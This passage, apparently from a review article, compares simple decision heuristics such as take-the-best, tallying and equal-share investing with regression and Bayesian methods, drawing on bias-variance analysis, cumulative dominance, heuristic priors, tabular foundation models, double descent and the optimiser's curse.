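Take-the-best computes the validity of each cue over all the training pairs and then sorts the cues by validity. The greedy version starts with the same cue but then sets aside every pair that this cue decides. It puts the cue with the highest validity on the remaining pairs second, and repeats the process for the rest. This accounts for overlap between cues. For instance, if nearly every city with a university also has a football team, the university cue adds little once the football cue has been applied.

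Both versions produce an ordered list of cues and a direction for each, so neither model is more complex. The greedy version usually fits the training data better. On the German cities, Şimşek and Buckmann report that the greedy order fits 75.6% of all pairs, compared with 74.2% for take-the-best and 75.8% for the best possible order. But when Brighton and Gigerenzer tested both versions on cities outside the training set, take-the-best was more accurate at nearly every sample size. Ignoring the overlap between cues helped even though the cues do overlap in these data, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.54.

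To find out why, Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial environments in which they knew the right answers and could measure bias and variance separately.

In the "binary" environment with six cues, the objects are in effect the numbers from 0 to 63, and the cues are their binary digits. The task is to say which of two numbers is larger. The first digit on which they differ always settles this, so take-the-best is perfect once it has the digits in the right order. With enough data it does find that order, and it has practically no bias. Yet it lost to the greedy version because its variance was higher, even though researchers had long thought that take-the-best should do well in this kind of environment.

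Over all pairs, the first digit has a validity of 1, the second 0.75, the third 0.625, and the last three about 0.56, 0.53 and 0.52. A small sample can easily put the last few in the wrong order, or even get the direction of one of them wrong. The greedy version evaluates the second digit only on pairs that share the first digit. On those pairs, the second digit is always right, while the third is right only 75% of the time. The same gap appears at every later step, which makes the correct next digit easy to identify.

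The "Guttman" environment is at the other extreme. It has 33 objects in a fixed ranking and 32 cues, and each cue marks whether an object is above a certain point in the ranking. Every cue has a validity of 1 and overlaps heavily with its neighbours. Any cue order works as long as the cue directions are right. Take-the-best beat the greedy version by a wide margin, and again the difference came almost entirely from variance.

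A likely reason is that the greedy version runs out of data. Three training objects make three pairs, and two cues are enough to decide all of them. The greedy version then has no pairs left for evaluating the other 30 cues, whereas take-the-best evaluates every cue on all three pairs. Brighton and Gigerenzer suggest that these shrinking sets of pairs may make the greedy version unstable, but they leave the question to future research.

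Real data sets seem to be closer to the second environment than to the first. Şimşek and Buckmann compared the two versions on their 63 data sets. In 35 of them, take-the-best was more accurate at some sample sizes and never less accurate. The greedy version had the same kind of advantage in four. In 22 there was no difference, often because a numerical cue came first and decided almost every pair. The advantage of take-the-best is largest when data are scarce, and after training on half of the objects, the two versions were equally accurate on average.

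### When the ignored cues would not have changed the answer

The decomposition above is for squared error. A choice between two options is more forgiving, because wrong weights do no harm unless they tip the choice the other way. A linear rule, such as regression, chooses option A over option B if

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ > 0

where dᵢ is A's value on cue i minus B's, and wᵢ is the weight of that cue. Only the sign of the sum matters. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, examines three conditions under which one can work out the sign without knowing the exact weights. To keep things simple, suppose that every cue points in the positive direction, so that all the weights are positive, and that the cues are in order from the largest weight to the smallest.

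Dominance is the strictest condition. Option A dominates B if it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. The linear rule must then choose A whatever the weights are. Tallying also chooses A, as does take-the-best with the cues in any order, and both require only the right direction for each cue.

Cumulative dominance also uses the order of the weights. Şimşek's example is a comparison of two piles of American coins:

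| Coin | Pile A | Pile B | Running total, A | Running total, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dollar | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Fifty cents | 4 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Ten cents | 2 | 1 | 12 | 9 |

Pile A doesn't dominate B, since it has fewer fifty-cent coins. But its running total is ahead at every step, so it cumulatively dominates B, and it must be worth more. Someone who knows only that a dollar is worth more than fifty cents, and fifty cents more than ten, can tell which pile to take. (A is worth $8.20 and B $5.60.)

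The proof consists of rearranging the sum. With three cues,

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ = (w₁ − w₂)d₁ + (w₂ − w₃)(d₁ + d₂) + w₃(d₁ + d₂ + d₃)

The factors w₁ − w₂, w₂ − w₃ and w₃ can't be negative when the weights are positive and in descending order. Each is multiplied by A's lead in one of the running totals. If A is never behind, every term on the right is zero or positive, so the sum is too. For the coins, the three terms are 0.5 × 3, 0.4 × 2 and 0.1 × 3, which add up to the $2.60 difference.

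A rule that decides by the first cue on which the options differ will agree, because that cue is the first place where one running total can get ahead of the other. Such rules, including take-the-best, are called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way. A rule with equal weights compares the final running totals, so it also agrees, except when it produces a tie.

The remaining condition is noncompensatory weights, such as 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 in the two-city example. These weights guarantee that the linear rule agrees with take-the-best only when the cues are yes/no. If the cues are numerical, and A is ahead by 0.1 on the first and behind by 1 on the second, take-the-best picks A, but the linear rule picks B because the sum is 0.1 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.4.

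Gigerenzer and Brighton list a related result that does not involve a linear rule. Katsikopoulos and Martignon showed in 2006 that take-the-best is optimal if the cues are independent once the right answer is fixed and each cue's odds are greater than the product of the odds of all later cues. A cue's odds are its validity divided by one minus its validity. Validities of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6 give odds of 9, 3 and 1.5, which meet the second condition because 9 is more than 3 × 1.5 and 3 is more than 1.5. Validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 don't meet it, because their odds are about 9, 4, 2.3 and 1.5, and the last three multiply to about 14, so the later cues together can outweigh the first.

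### How common these conditions are

Şimşek looked for the three conditions in 51 data sets from fields such as biology, economics and sport, each with 12 to 601 objects. She fitted the linear rule with a form of regression that keeps weights small to reduce variance, which made it slightly more accurate than ordinary regression. She used two versions of each data set, one with the original numbers and one with every numerical cue split at the median into a yes/no cue.

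| | Original cues | Yes/no cues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with dominance, average | 25% | 51% |
| Pairs with cumulative dominance, average | 58% | 87% |
| Pairs in which the first differing cue agrees with the linear rule, average | 83% | 93% |
| Accuracy of the lexicographic rule relative to the linear rule, median | 96.1% | 99.6% |
| The same, in the worst data set | 51.4% | 78.9% |

(The first two rows include pairs that count as equivalent, for which the linear rule has to guess.)

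With yes/no cues, a rule that stops at the first difference was about as accurate in the typical data set as one that adds up all the cues. The main reason was cumulative dominance, not noncompensatory weights. On average, only 17% of the fitted linear rules had noncompensatory weights, and in 32 of the 51 data sets almost none did. Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth (2005), in *Cumulative dominance and heuristic performance in binary multi-attribute choice*, had reached the same conclusion about cumulative dominance mathematically, for a similar rule that eliminates options one cue at a time.

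The match is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because turning numbers into yes/no cues also hurt the linear rule, lowering its average accuracy from 79% to 74%. With the original numbers, the lexicographic rule was a few percent behind in the typical data set and far behind in the worst one. Katsikopoulos, Egozcue and Garcia (2014), in *Cumulative dominance in multi-attribute choice*, also warn against taking cumulative dominance for granted. With continuous attributes, a cumulatively dominant option was common in only a minority of the choice problems they studied. When one existed, though, it was nearly always the best option, even when the value of one attribute depended on another.

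The three conditions also occur in sequences of decisions. *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris* (2016) found that they are common in Tetris, so a player can usually choose well among the available moves without a good formula for evaluating positions.

Şimşek and Brighton partly disagree about how much these conditions explain. Brighton and Gigerenzer object that research on noncompensatory cues looked only at bias, and their binary environment shows that a perfect match between rule and environment does not guarantee good predictions. Şimşek replies to the general charge that such structures matter only for fitting by pointing out that the tests on the 51 data sets used pairs of objects that had not been used to fit the linear rule. But the lexicographic rule in that study took its cue order and directions from the linear rule instead of learning them, and learning them is where take-the-best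 failed in the binary environment.

The two positions are compatible. If a simple rule makes the same choices as the linear rule, it can only match its accuracy. The structure keeps the extra bias small, as a true value close to 0 does in the example of the person who always guesses 0. A small reduction in variance is then enough to make the simple rule more accurate. Without that reduction, the linear rule will be at least as good in most cases, and methods that can learn more complicated patterns may be better than both.

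### Conditions that favour or disfavour simple rules

According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, Einhorn and Hogarth found in 1975 that tallying does well against regression when, roughly, the cues explain at most half of the variation in the outcome, there are at most ten objects per cue, and the cues are correlated. Correlation matters because it makes the separate effects of the cues harder for regression to estimate. If two cues have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each one's estimated weight is about five times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

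The table lists the main conditions and whether each works through variance or through structure.

| Condition | Effect | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Few observations per cue | Favours simple rules | Variance: complex methods can't pin down their weights |
| Noisy outcomes | Favours simple rules | Variance: flexible methods fit more of the noise |
| Strongly overlapping cues | Favours simple rules | Variance: separate weights are hard to estimate |
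| People know the cue directions beforehand | Favours simple rules | Variance: the rule has less to learn from the sample |
| Yes/no cues | Favours simple rules | Structure: cumulative dominance holds in most pairs |
| Each cue outweighs all the later ones | Favours take-the-best if its order is known | Structure: later yes/no cues can't change the answer |
| Plenty of data | Disfavours simple rules | Variance: complex methods become stable, and the simple rule keeps its bias |
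| Cues that look nearly useless until earlier cues have tied | Disfavours take-the-best | Variance: a small sample often gives the wrong order |
| Finely graded numerical cues | Disfavours simple rules | Structure: dominance is rarer, and a large lead on a later cue can outweigh a small one on the first |
| Several weak cues that together outweigh a strong one | Disfavours take-the-best | Structure: stopping early gives a different answer |
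| Very unequal weights without cumulative dominance | Disfavours tallying | Structure: weak cues can outvote a strong one |

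## Is a successful heuristic just Bayesian reasoning with a strong prior?

Tallying and take-the-best make the same choices as certain Bayesian methods with extremely strong priors. On the data sets that made these heuristics famous, Bayesian methods with weaker priors predicted better than either heuristic. How much this matters depends on whether people can find a suitable prior for a given problem, and researchers disagree most about whether they can.

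### Between ignoring the data and trusting them

In the earlier example of estimating a single quantity, one person averaged the observations, each with a variance of 1, and another ignored them and always guessed 0. A Bayesian who expects the quantity to be near 0, but isn't sure, gives an estimate between theirs. If this person's prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 0.25, then after n observations Bayes' rule gives an estimate of n/(n + 4) times their average, with an expected squared error of 1/(n + 4). The 4 is the variance of an observation divided by the variance of the prior.

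| Observations | Always guessing 0 | Averaging | Combining with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.0096 |

These errors are averages over the values the prior allows, weighted by each value's probability. Combining is always best, but its advantage over averaging becomes tiny when data are plentiful.

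This only works if the prior is about right. If the true value is 2, the Bayesian with one observation has an expected error of 2.60, while using the observation itself as the estimate gives 1.00. A prior can also be too strong. With a prior variance of 0.01, the estimate is about 1% of a single observation, which is almost the same as always guessing 0.

### How a strong prior turns into tallying

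Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, proved that tallying is the extreme case of a Bayesian method in much the same way. They started from ridge regression, which picks the weights that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + θ · Σ wⱼ²

Here yᵢ is an outcome, ŷᵢ is the weighted sum of cues that predicts it, wⱼ is the weight of cue j, and θ sets the penalty for large weights. With θ = 0 this is ordinary regression.

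The penalty is equivalent to a prior. Suppose each weight has a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and variance η², and the outcomes have error variance σ². The most probable weights are then the ridge weights with θ = σ²/η², because multiplying the prior by the probability of the data adds their logarithms, and the logarithm of a bell curve is a negative square. A narrower prior gives a larger penalty.

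Ridge regression alone does not lead to tallying. As the penalty grows, all the weights shrink towards zero but stay proportional to how well each cue did by itself. A yes/no cue that was right 16 times and wrong 4 times keeps three times the weight of one that was right 12 times and wrong 8 times, because the first was right 12 more times than it was wrong and the second only 4 more.

Parpart and colleagues therefore added an assumption that Dawes had also made, that people know beforehand which way each cue points. Their "half-ridge" prior keeps only the half of the bell curve with the right sign. Each weight can be written as wⱼ = ηvⱼ, where η is the prior's width, so every prediction is η times a sum of cues weighted by the v's. As the prior tightens and η approaches zero, the predictions approach zero whatever the v's are, so every set of v's fits the data equally well. The estimates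 of the v's then depend only on their prior, which is the same half bell curve for every cue, with a mean of √(2/π), or about 0.80. Every weight therefore approaches 0.80η. Since a choice between two options depends only on the sign of the weighted sum, this common factor makes no difference, and the method just counts cues.

The table shows what happens to the two cues above during this process, assuming that the cues don't overlap, that the options differ on both cues in all 20 training pairs, and that the error variance is 1.

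| Width of the prior (η) | Weight of the better cue | Weight of the weaker cue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.602 | 0.273 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.123 | 0.086 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.0084 | 0.0081 | 1.04 |

(The ratio starts at 2.2 instead of 3 because ruling out negative weights raises the estimate for the weaker cue.)

Take-the-best needs a different prior, one that suppresses the overlap between cues. The model predicts the outcome once for each cue, and the prior reduces the other cues' influence on that prediction. In the limit, each prediction uses a single cue with a weight of 2v − 1, where v is now the cue's validity, so validities of 0.9 and 0.6 give weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The model then follows the prediction furthest from zero, which comes from the most valid cue that differs between the options. This derivation is less satisfying than the one for tallying, because the rule of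 following only the strongest prediction does not come from the prior, and Parpart and colleagues added it separately. If the model instead takes a majority vote of the predictions, the same prior leads to tallying.

### Moderate priors did best

Parpart and colleagues tested the half-ridge model on the 20 data sets that Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein had collected, training it on 10, 20 or 115 pairs. Intermediate priors predicted better than tallying in all 20 data sets, at every training size. Regression also beat tallying in this test, but the researchers had given both methods the cue directions, so regression could not estimate them wrongly. When the methods had to learn the directions from small samples, the heuristics again outperformed regression. The model for take-the-best also did best with an intermediate prior in all 20 data sets.

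They conclude that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best policy. On this view, heuristics beat ordinary regression because regression has in effect no prior, so it overfits small samples. Tallying has the opposite fault, since no amount of data can change its weights.

The test favoured the Bayesian models more than real use would. Parpart and colleagues tried a range of prior strengths and compared their accuracy on the test pairs, whereas someone making real predictions has to pick a strength beforehand. They also took the cue directions from the full data, which include the test pairs. Finally, they divided pairs rather than objects between training and testing. In the house-price data, for example, 22 houses make 231 pairs, so a training set of 100 pairs includes each house about nine times. The test pairs therefore contain few unfamiliar houses, which probably favours methods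 that learn more from the data. These choices are unlikely to explain a win in all 20 data sets, but they may have made the wins larger.

In a follow-up study, *Robust Priors for Regularized Regression*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2021) made the choice of prior strength less critical by pulling the regression weights towards a heuristic instead of towards zero. With tallying as the target, every cue starts with the same weight, and with take-the-best each weight starts at twice the next. The data then move the weights away from these values. They trained the models on 50 pairs from each of the same 20 data sets. Ordinary ridge regression did well overall but lost accuracy when the penalty was very large. The versions with heuristic priors did well at every strength, because even the strongest penalty left them with a sensible rule. Shuffled regression weights did not work as a target,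 so it matters that the heuristics were reasonable guesses about the world.

### The objection from large worlds

Defenders of ecological rationality reply that this analysis assumes too much knowledge. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, argue that probability theory is the best tool when people know all the options, consequences and probabilities, but that other situations call for heuristics that are robust rather than optimal. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, gives the introduction of a new product as an example of an ill-defined situation. As with Savage's picnic, there is no complete list of possibilities to assign prior probabilities to. Calling a prior "appropriate" in such a situation assumes that someone has already quantified the uncertainty.

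Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, apply this objection to Parpart and colleagues. They write that the analysis covers only some basic heuristics and simple problems, and makes strong assumptions about known states and outcomes. Drawing on Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer, they add that such accounts give no insight into how people actually make decisions.

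The point about process is correct. Parpart and colleagues proved that two methods give the same answers, which doesn't mean that a person counting cues is updating a probability distribution. They leave open whether the brain uses heuristics or something closer to the intermediate models. A matching prior is also weak evidence that Bayesian reasoning explains why a heuristic works, because many rules have one. Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s that, under fairly general conditions, a decision rule is Bayesian for some prior, or a limit of such rules, if no other rule does at least as well in every case and better in some. The comparison with intermediate priors is much better evidence.

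The objection from large worlds is not a good defense of the results on the 20 data sets, because the outcomes were known and the training and test cases came from the same source. Gigerenzer's group used these data to argue that ignoring information can improve predictions, but a method that ignores less did better on them. The objection is much stronger for decisions like the new product, where past cases may be a poor guide. But someone who tallies there also assumes that the listed cues matter about equally and that their directions won't change, among other things, and these assumptions are no safer when left unstated than when written down as a prior.

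### Learning a prior from millions of invented tables

If nobody knows the right prior, a computer might be able to learn a good enough one. The best-known attempt is TabPFN, one of the tabular foundation models mentioned earlier. It is a neural network now developed by the company Prior Labs.

During training, a program randomly generates a causal model, with some variables and rules for how they affect each other, and uses it to produce a table. It then hides the outcome in some rows, and the network has to predict the hidden outcomes from the other rows. The developers repeat this with millions of generated tables, adjusting the network each time to reduce its errors. With a suitable measure of error, the best possible predictions are the ones that Bayes' rule gives when the prior is the table generator. A network that predicts well on these tables is therefore approximating Bayesian inference,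 as *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains, although nobody has written the prior as a formula. When given the known rows of a real table together with the new ones, the network predicts the missing outcomes without any change to its weights. In *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), this took a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost, a popular program that, like LightGBM, builds decision trees one after another.

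According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), version 2 was the first tabular foundation model to beat tuned programs of this kind on standard benchmarks. In September 2026, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported first place among 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets. A version that uses extra computation per prediction beat the best method that was not a foundation model in 96% of comparisons. TabPFN-3.5 also beat AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many models, by 130 points on the chess rating scale, which corresponds to winning about 68% of the time.

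The results are more mixed outside such benchmarks. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) includes a comparison of TabPFN-3 with XGBoost on medical data:

| Data set | TabPFN-3 | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.842 | 0.828 |
| Heart disease | 0.901 | 0.885 |
| Intensive care (MIMIC) | 0.792 | 0.819 |
| Intensive care (eICU) | 0.759 | 0.792 |

Higher scores are better. TabPFN-3 leads on diabetes and heart disease by less than the variation between runs, while XGBoost leads on the two intensive-care data sets by clearly more than that variation.

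These results weaken the claim that Bayesian methods need the right prior to work well. TabPFN was trained on synthetic tables from a single generator, yet it predicts well on many unrelated real tables, so a prior can be useful if it is broad enough. There is also much less reason to choose between a rigid rule and a flexible one, because the network can rely on the prior when a table has few rows and on the data when it has many. The published comparisons are against trees and other networks, so we don't know whether TabPFN would beat take-the-best after seeing only seven objects.

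The weak spots are roughly where the objection from large worlds would lead us to expect them. In some tests, a model must predict outcomes for a hospital or country absent from its training rows, or for a later period. According to Prior Labs, conventional neural networks tuned for the task still do best on these tests and on very large tables. However, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of them on new groups and later periods when tables have at most 100,000 rows. Part of the improvement came from adjusting the table generator to produce more data of this kind, which the engineers could do because they knew what kind of change to expect. In all of these tests, someone has already chosen the table's columns and possible outcomes.

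### Priors learned from language models

Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, used a similar method to study people. They wanted to combine the two sides of this dispute in a model that was Bayesian in form but took its prior from everyday problems. They asked a large language model to invent about 10,000 tasks in which one quantity predicts another, such as a person's weight from the calories they eat, and to supply realistic numbers. About 75% of the relations were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic, and the linear ones mostly sloped upwards. The researchers then trained a neural network on these tasks and called it ERMI, for ecologically rational meta-learned inference.

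ERMI learned in many of the ways people do. It did better on rising lines than falling ones, with an average squared error of 0.53 versus 0.93, and it did worse on curves that go up and down. In one experiment, people looked at scatter plots and drew the curve they thought lay behind the points. The average squared difference between ERMI's curves and theirs was 0.017 within the range of the points and 0.022 beyond it. For a similar network trained on a hand-designed prior, the differences were 0.026 and 0.042.

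ERMI learned to predict rising lines because most of its training tasks had them, not because anyone built in that rule. So some human habits that look like heuristics could be reasonable inferences from a prior that fits everyday life. The invented classification tasks were also mostly linear, with only a few features that mattered much. In such an environment, a rule that uses few cues loses little accuracy.

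This is evidence about how people think, but it doesn't show that the learned prior predicts more accurately than a heuristic. The prior also comes from a language model, which learns from what people write, so its invented tasks may reflect human expectations about the world as well as the world itself. Jagadish and colleagues checked the tasks against real data sets and found similar statistics, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

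### Why very large models can still predict well

TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million adjustable numbers, far more than the number of entries in most tables. They don't cause overfitting in the usual way, because nobody adjusts them to the user's table. But many other neural networks have more adjustable numbers than training examples, fit those examples perfectly and still predict new cases well. The earlier account of variance seems to rule this out.

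A pattern that Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named "double descent" in 2019 helps explain this. As a model grows, its error on new cases falls and then rises, as in the London temperature example. The error peaks when the model is just flexible enough to fit every training example, and can fall again as the model grows further.

Linear regression shows why. Suppose there are 30 training examples, and the inputs are uncorrelated and follow bell curves. When many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, the method uses the set with the smallest sum of squares. With p inputs, the variance of the predictions on new cases, as a multiple of the noise variance, is p/(29 − p) when p is below 29 and 30/(p − 31) when p is above 31.

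| Inputs | Variance relative to noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 2.2 |
| 28 | 28 |
| 32 | 30 |
| 60 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 0.11 |

With about 30 inputs, there is hardly any choice of weights, and fitting the noise usually takes very large ones. With 300 inputs, there are endless ways to fit it, and the smallest weights spread the noise across so many inputs that it barely affects new predictions. Choosing the smallest weights gives the same answer as ridge regression with a penalty that approaches zero. In linear regression, the usual training procedure, which starts with weights of zero and adjusts them in small steps, also reaches this solution. So even a very flexible model can have a built-in bias toward certain solutions that works like a prior. Deep networks seem to have similar biases, but nobody has fully explained them.

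Low variance is not enough for good predictions. If all 300 inputs matter equally, the smallest weights that fit 30 examples miss about 90% of the true pattern. Very large models do well when most of the pattern lies in a few strong combinations of inputs, which training picks up first. As with heuristics, success depends on how well the method's built-in assumptions match the environment.

Double descent therefore weakens the argument for simplicity in itself. Counting a method's adjustable parameters is a poor way to judge how much its predictions will vary from sample to sample. In a 2025 paper, Marina Dubova and 14 colleagues, including Gigerenzer, asked whether Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, is "losing its edge". They discuss the benefits of having more parameters than data points, and conclude that complex models are sometimes essential in science. That conclusion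 is compatible with simple rules doing well in some environments, but not with a general rule that fewer parameters mean better predictions.

### Can doubt about the evidence justify stopping early?

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, tries to reconcile the two sides differently, arguing that even an agent with unlimited computing power should stop after a few cues if it is unsure how reliable its evidence is.

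The argument uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents choose whatever minimises their "expected free energy". This score combines how well the expected outcomes match the agent's preferences with how much the agent expects to learn. Bogdan's agent looks at cues one at a time and doesn't know the overall precision of its beliefs and cues. Each cue tells it something about the world, and also changes its belief about that precision. Bogdan counts the second change as a cost, so the net benefit of the k-th cue is

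ΔG(k) = I(k) − C(k)

where I(k) is the expected information about the world and C(k) is the expected change in the belief about precision. Later cues add less and less information. If the agent is unsure enough about precision, the cost eventually exceeds the benefit and the agent should stop. In Bogdan's simulations with 30 cues, the best stopping point fell from 30 to 5 as the variance of the agent's belief about precision rose from 0.05 to 2.

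The result depends on penalising an agent for changing its beliefs about precision. An ideal reasoner who maximises expected utility has no such penalty, and Bogdan acknowledges that using expected utility instead "would dissolve the FEH result". Many versions of active inference even reward learning about unknown parameters. The theorem describes an agent with a different goal, so it doesn't overturn Good's result that free information can't make an ideal Bayesian worse off in expectation. Bogdan gives little independent reason to want this different goal.

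The link with take-the-best is also weaker than it first appears. Bogdan proves that his agent makes the same choices as take-the-best if each cue's log odds are greater than the sum of the log odds of all later cues. This is the condition Katsikopoulos and Martignon found in 2006, since adding log odds is equivalent to multiplying odds. When it holds, an agent that used all the cues would also make the same choices, so stopping early doesn't change accuracy. In a simpler version of the model with yes/no cues, stopping after exactly one cue was best in only 40 of the 1,875 settings Bogdan tried.

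Bogdan then tested a prediction about language models, treating each step of written reasoning as a cue. If the theory is right, longer reasoning should make answers worse on questions where a model can't estimate how reliable its evidence is. He gave 45 questions to five small or medium-sized open models and two frontier systems. He assigned five lengths of reasoning, from none to unlimited, and collected 7,875 responses. The uncertain questions included one-off political forecasts, moral dilemmas and puzzles about made-up facts.

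Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on the uncertain questions by an estimated 17 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 26), but not on matched questions with definite answers. Bogdan had registered the prediction and set a minimum drop of 6 points before collecting the data, which makes the result more credible. The effect was clear in the more capable open models. The two frontier systems showed only a tendency in the same direction, and the two weakest models showed either no effect or the opposite effect.

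The experiment is good evidence that longer reasoning can hurt on some questions, but much weaker evidence for the theory. Bogdan chose the uncertain questions partly because they have no objectively correct probabilities, so "accuracy" on them depends heavily on how one grades the answers. A reasoning step also differs from a cue, such as whether a city has a university, because it only reworks what the model already has instead of adding a new fact. Longer reasoning could therefore hurt accuracy because models make mistakes or abandon a good first answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations from Bogdan's, since he tested only whether accuracy would fall, not whether the decline would begin at the stopping point his equations predict.

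## Why can maximising backfire when the model of the world is wrong?

Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value is likely to pick one whose value they have overestimated. This does little harm when the estimates are good, but when they are poor, searching for the best option can do worse than following a rule that requires no estimates. Researchers have often found this when comparing ways to divide money between investments.

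### The optimiser's curse

Suppose ten options are all worth exactly 0, and someone estimates each one's value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. Whoever picks that option expects 1.54 on average and gets 0. The average disappointment is 0.56 with two options and 2.51 with a hundred.

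The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. Their example, which *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options and an average disappointment of 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulation results, but the main pattern did not change. The disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options get further apart, because errors then have less influence on which option looks best.

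The usual correction is to shrink the estimates with a prior. In the table, the true values are either all 0 or normally distributed across options with mean 0 and variance 1. Both priors have a variance of 1.

| True values | Prior | Expected from the best-looking option | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | None | 1.54 | 0 |
| All 0 | Centred on 0 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Vary around 0 | None | 2.18 | 1.09 |
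| Vary around 0 | Centred on 0 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Vary around 0 | Centred on 1 | 1.59 | 1.09 |

The disappointment disappears only in the fourth row, where the prior matches the way the true values vary.

The person picks the same option in all five rows because the estimates are equally reliable, so shrinking them doesn't change their order. The curse then does harm only if the person acts on the inflated number, for example by turning down an alternative that is certain to be worth 1.2. When some estimates are noisier than others, the prior also affects the choice. Suppose option A has an estimate of 1 with a standard error of 0.5, and option B has an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 2. A prior with mean 0 and variance 1 shrinks these to 0.8 and 0.4, so A is better, but B is better if the prior variance is above 3.5.

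One can also estimate the prior from the options themselves, which statisticians call hierarchical Bayesian analysis. For example, if the errors have a variance of 1 and the estimates have a variance of 2, about half of the variation in the estimates is real. Smith and Winkler used this method, as did a similar paper a year later, according to a co-author's blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026). It works best with many comparable options, because with only ten, the estimated variance is typically off by almost half.

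### What Markowitz's rule has to estimate

Investing is the best-studied case of this problem. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money between risky assets if one cares only about the average return and its variance. The investor maximises

expected return − (γ/2) × variance

where γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. The best amounts to invest are then

x = (1/γ) Σ⁻¹μ

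Here μ lists each asset's expected return above the interest on safe savings, and Σ is the table of variances and covariances, which describe how much each asset moves and how closely it moves with the others. If the investor knows μ and Σ, no other division scores higher.

With 25 assets, real investors have to estimate 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances from past returns. With 50 assets, they have to estimate 1,325 numbers.

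Small errors in these numbers can have huge effects, as an example from DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, shows. Two assets both return 8% a year on average with a volatility (standard deviation) of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best division is half and half. Now suppose the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%. For two equally volatile assets, the formula makes the weights proportional to each asset's expected return minus the correlation times the other's:

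0.09 − 0.99 × 0.08 = 0.0108
0.08 − 0.99 × 0.09 = −0.0091

The weights, scaled to add up to 100%, are 635% and −535%. To follow them, the investor would have to borrow and sell more than five times their wealth in the second asset to buy more of the first. Since the assets really have the same return, this portfolio still earns 8% on average, but its volatility is 26% instead of 20%.

An error of one percentage point is normal, because with ten years of data the standard error of the difference between the two average returns is about 0.9 points. The formula treats the whole difference as real, so it puts the most money into the assets whose returns the investor has overestimated.

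### The contest with equal shares

The simplest alternative is 1/N, which splits the money equally among N assets and requires no estimates. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) tested 14 models, including Markowitz's rule and many refinements of it, against 1/N on seven data sets. In the main test, they fitted each model to the previous 120 months of returns, recorded how its portfolio did in the next month, then moved forward a month and repeated the process.

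They mainly compared Sharpe ratios. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the safe rate divided by its standard deviation, so it rewards return and penalises risk. These are monthly figures for three of the data sets, from the 2006 draft:

| Assets | Markowitz with hindsight | Markowitz in practice | 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| Country indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
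| US shares grouped by size and book value, plus four factors | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

Markowitz's rule would have done much better than 1/N for an investor who knew the average returns and covariances of the whole period in advance, but it did worse than 1/N for investors who had to estimate them.

None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N. Bayesian versions that pulled the expected returns towards a common value improved only slightly on Markowitz's rule, because they didn't pull them far enough. The models that came closest to beating 1/N used only the covariances, not the expected returns, and limited how extreme the weights could be. One of them had a higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N in four of the six data sets with published results, but only one of those differences was statistically significant.

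DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how many months of data Markowitz's rule would need. If the investor knows the covariances and has to estimate only the expected returns, it does better than 1/N on average when the number of months, M, satisfies

M > N / (S² − E²)

where S is the Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio and E is that of 1/N. For the US stock market they used S = 0.15 and E = 0.12, so S² − E² is 0.0081. The formula then gives 3,086 months for 25 assets and 6,173 for 50, or roughly 250 and 500 years. Having to estimate the covariances too makes the wait longer.

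Gigerenzer has written that investors would need about 500 years of data before the complex method beats 1/N. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that 1/N reaches 80% of the best possible Sharpe ratio. If the best possible ratio is 0.40 and 1/N's is 0.20, the formula gives only 208 months for 25 assets, or about 17 years. In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins describes often repeating the 500-year figure, then deciding to stop after reading the replies to it.

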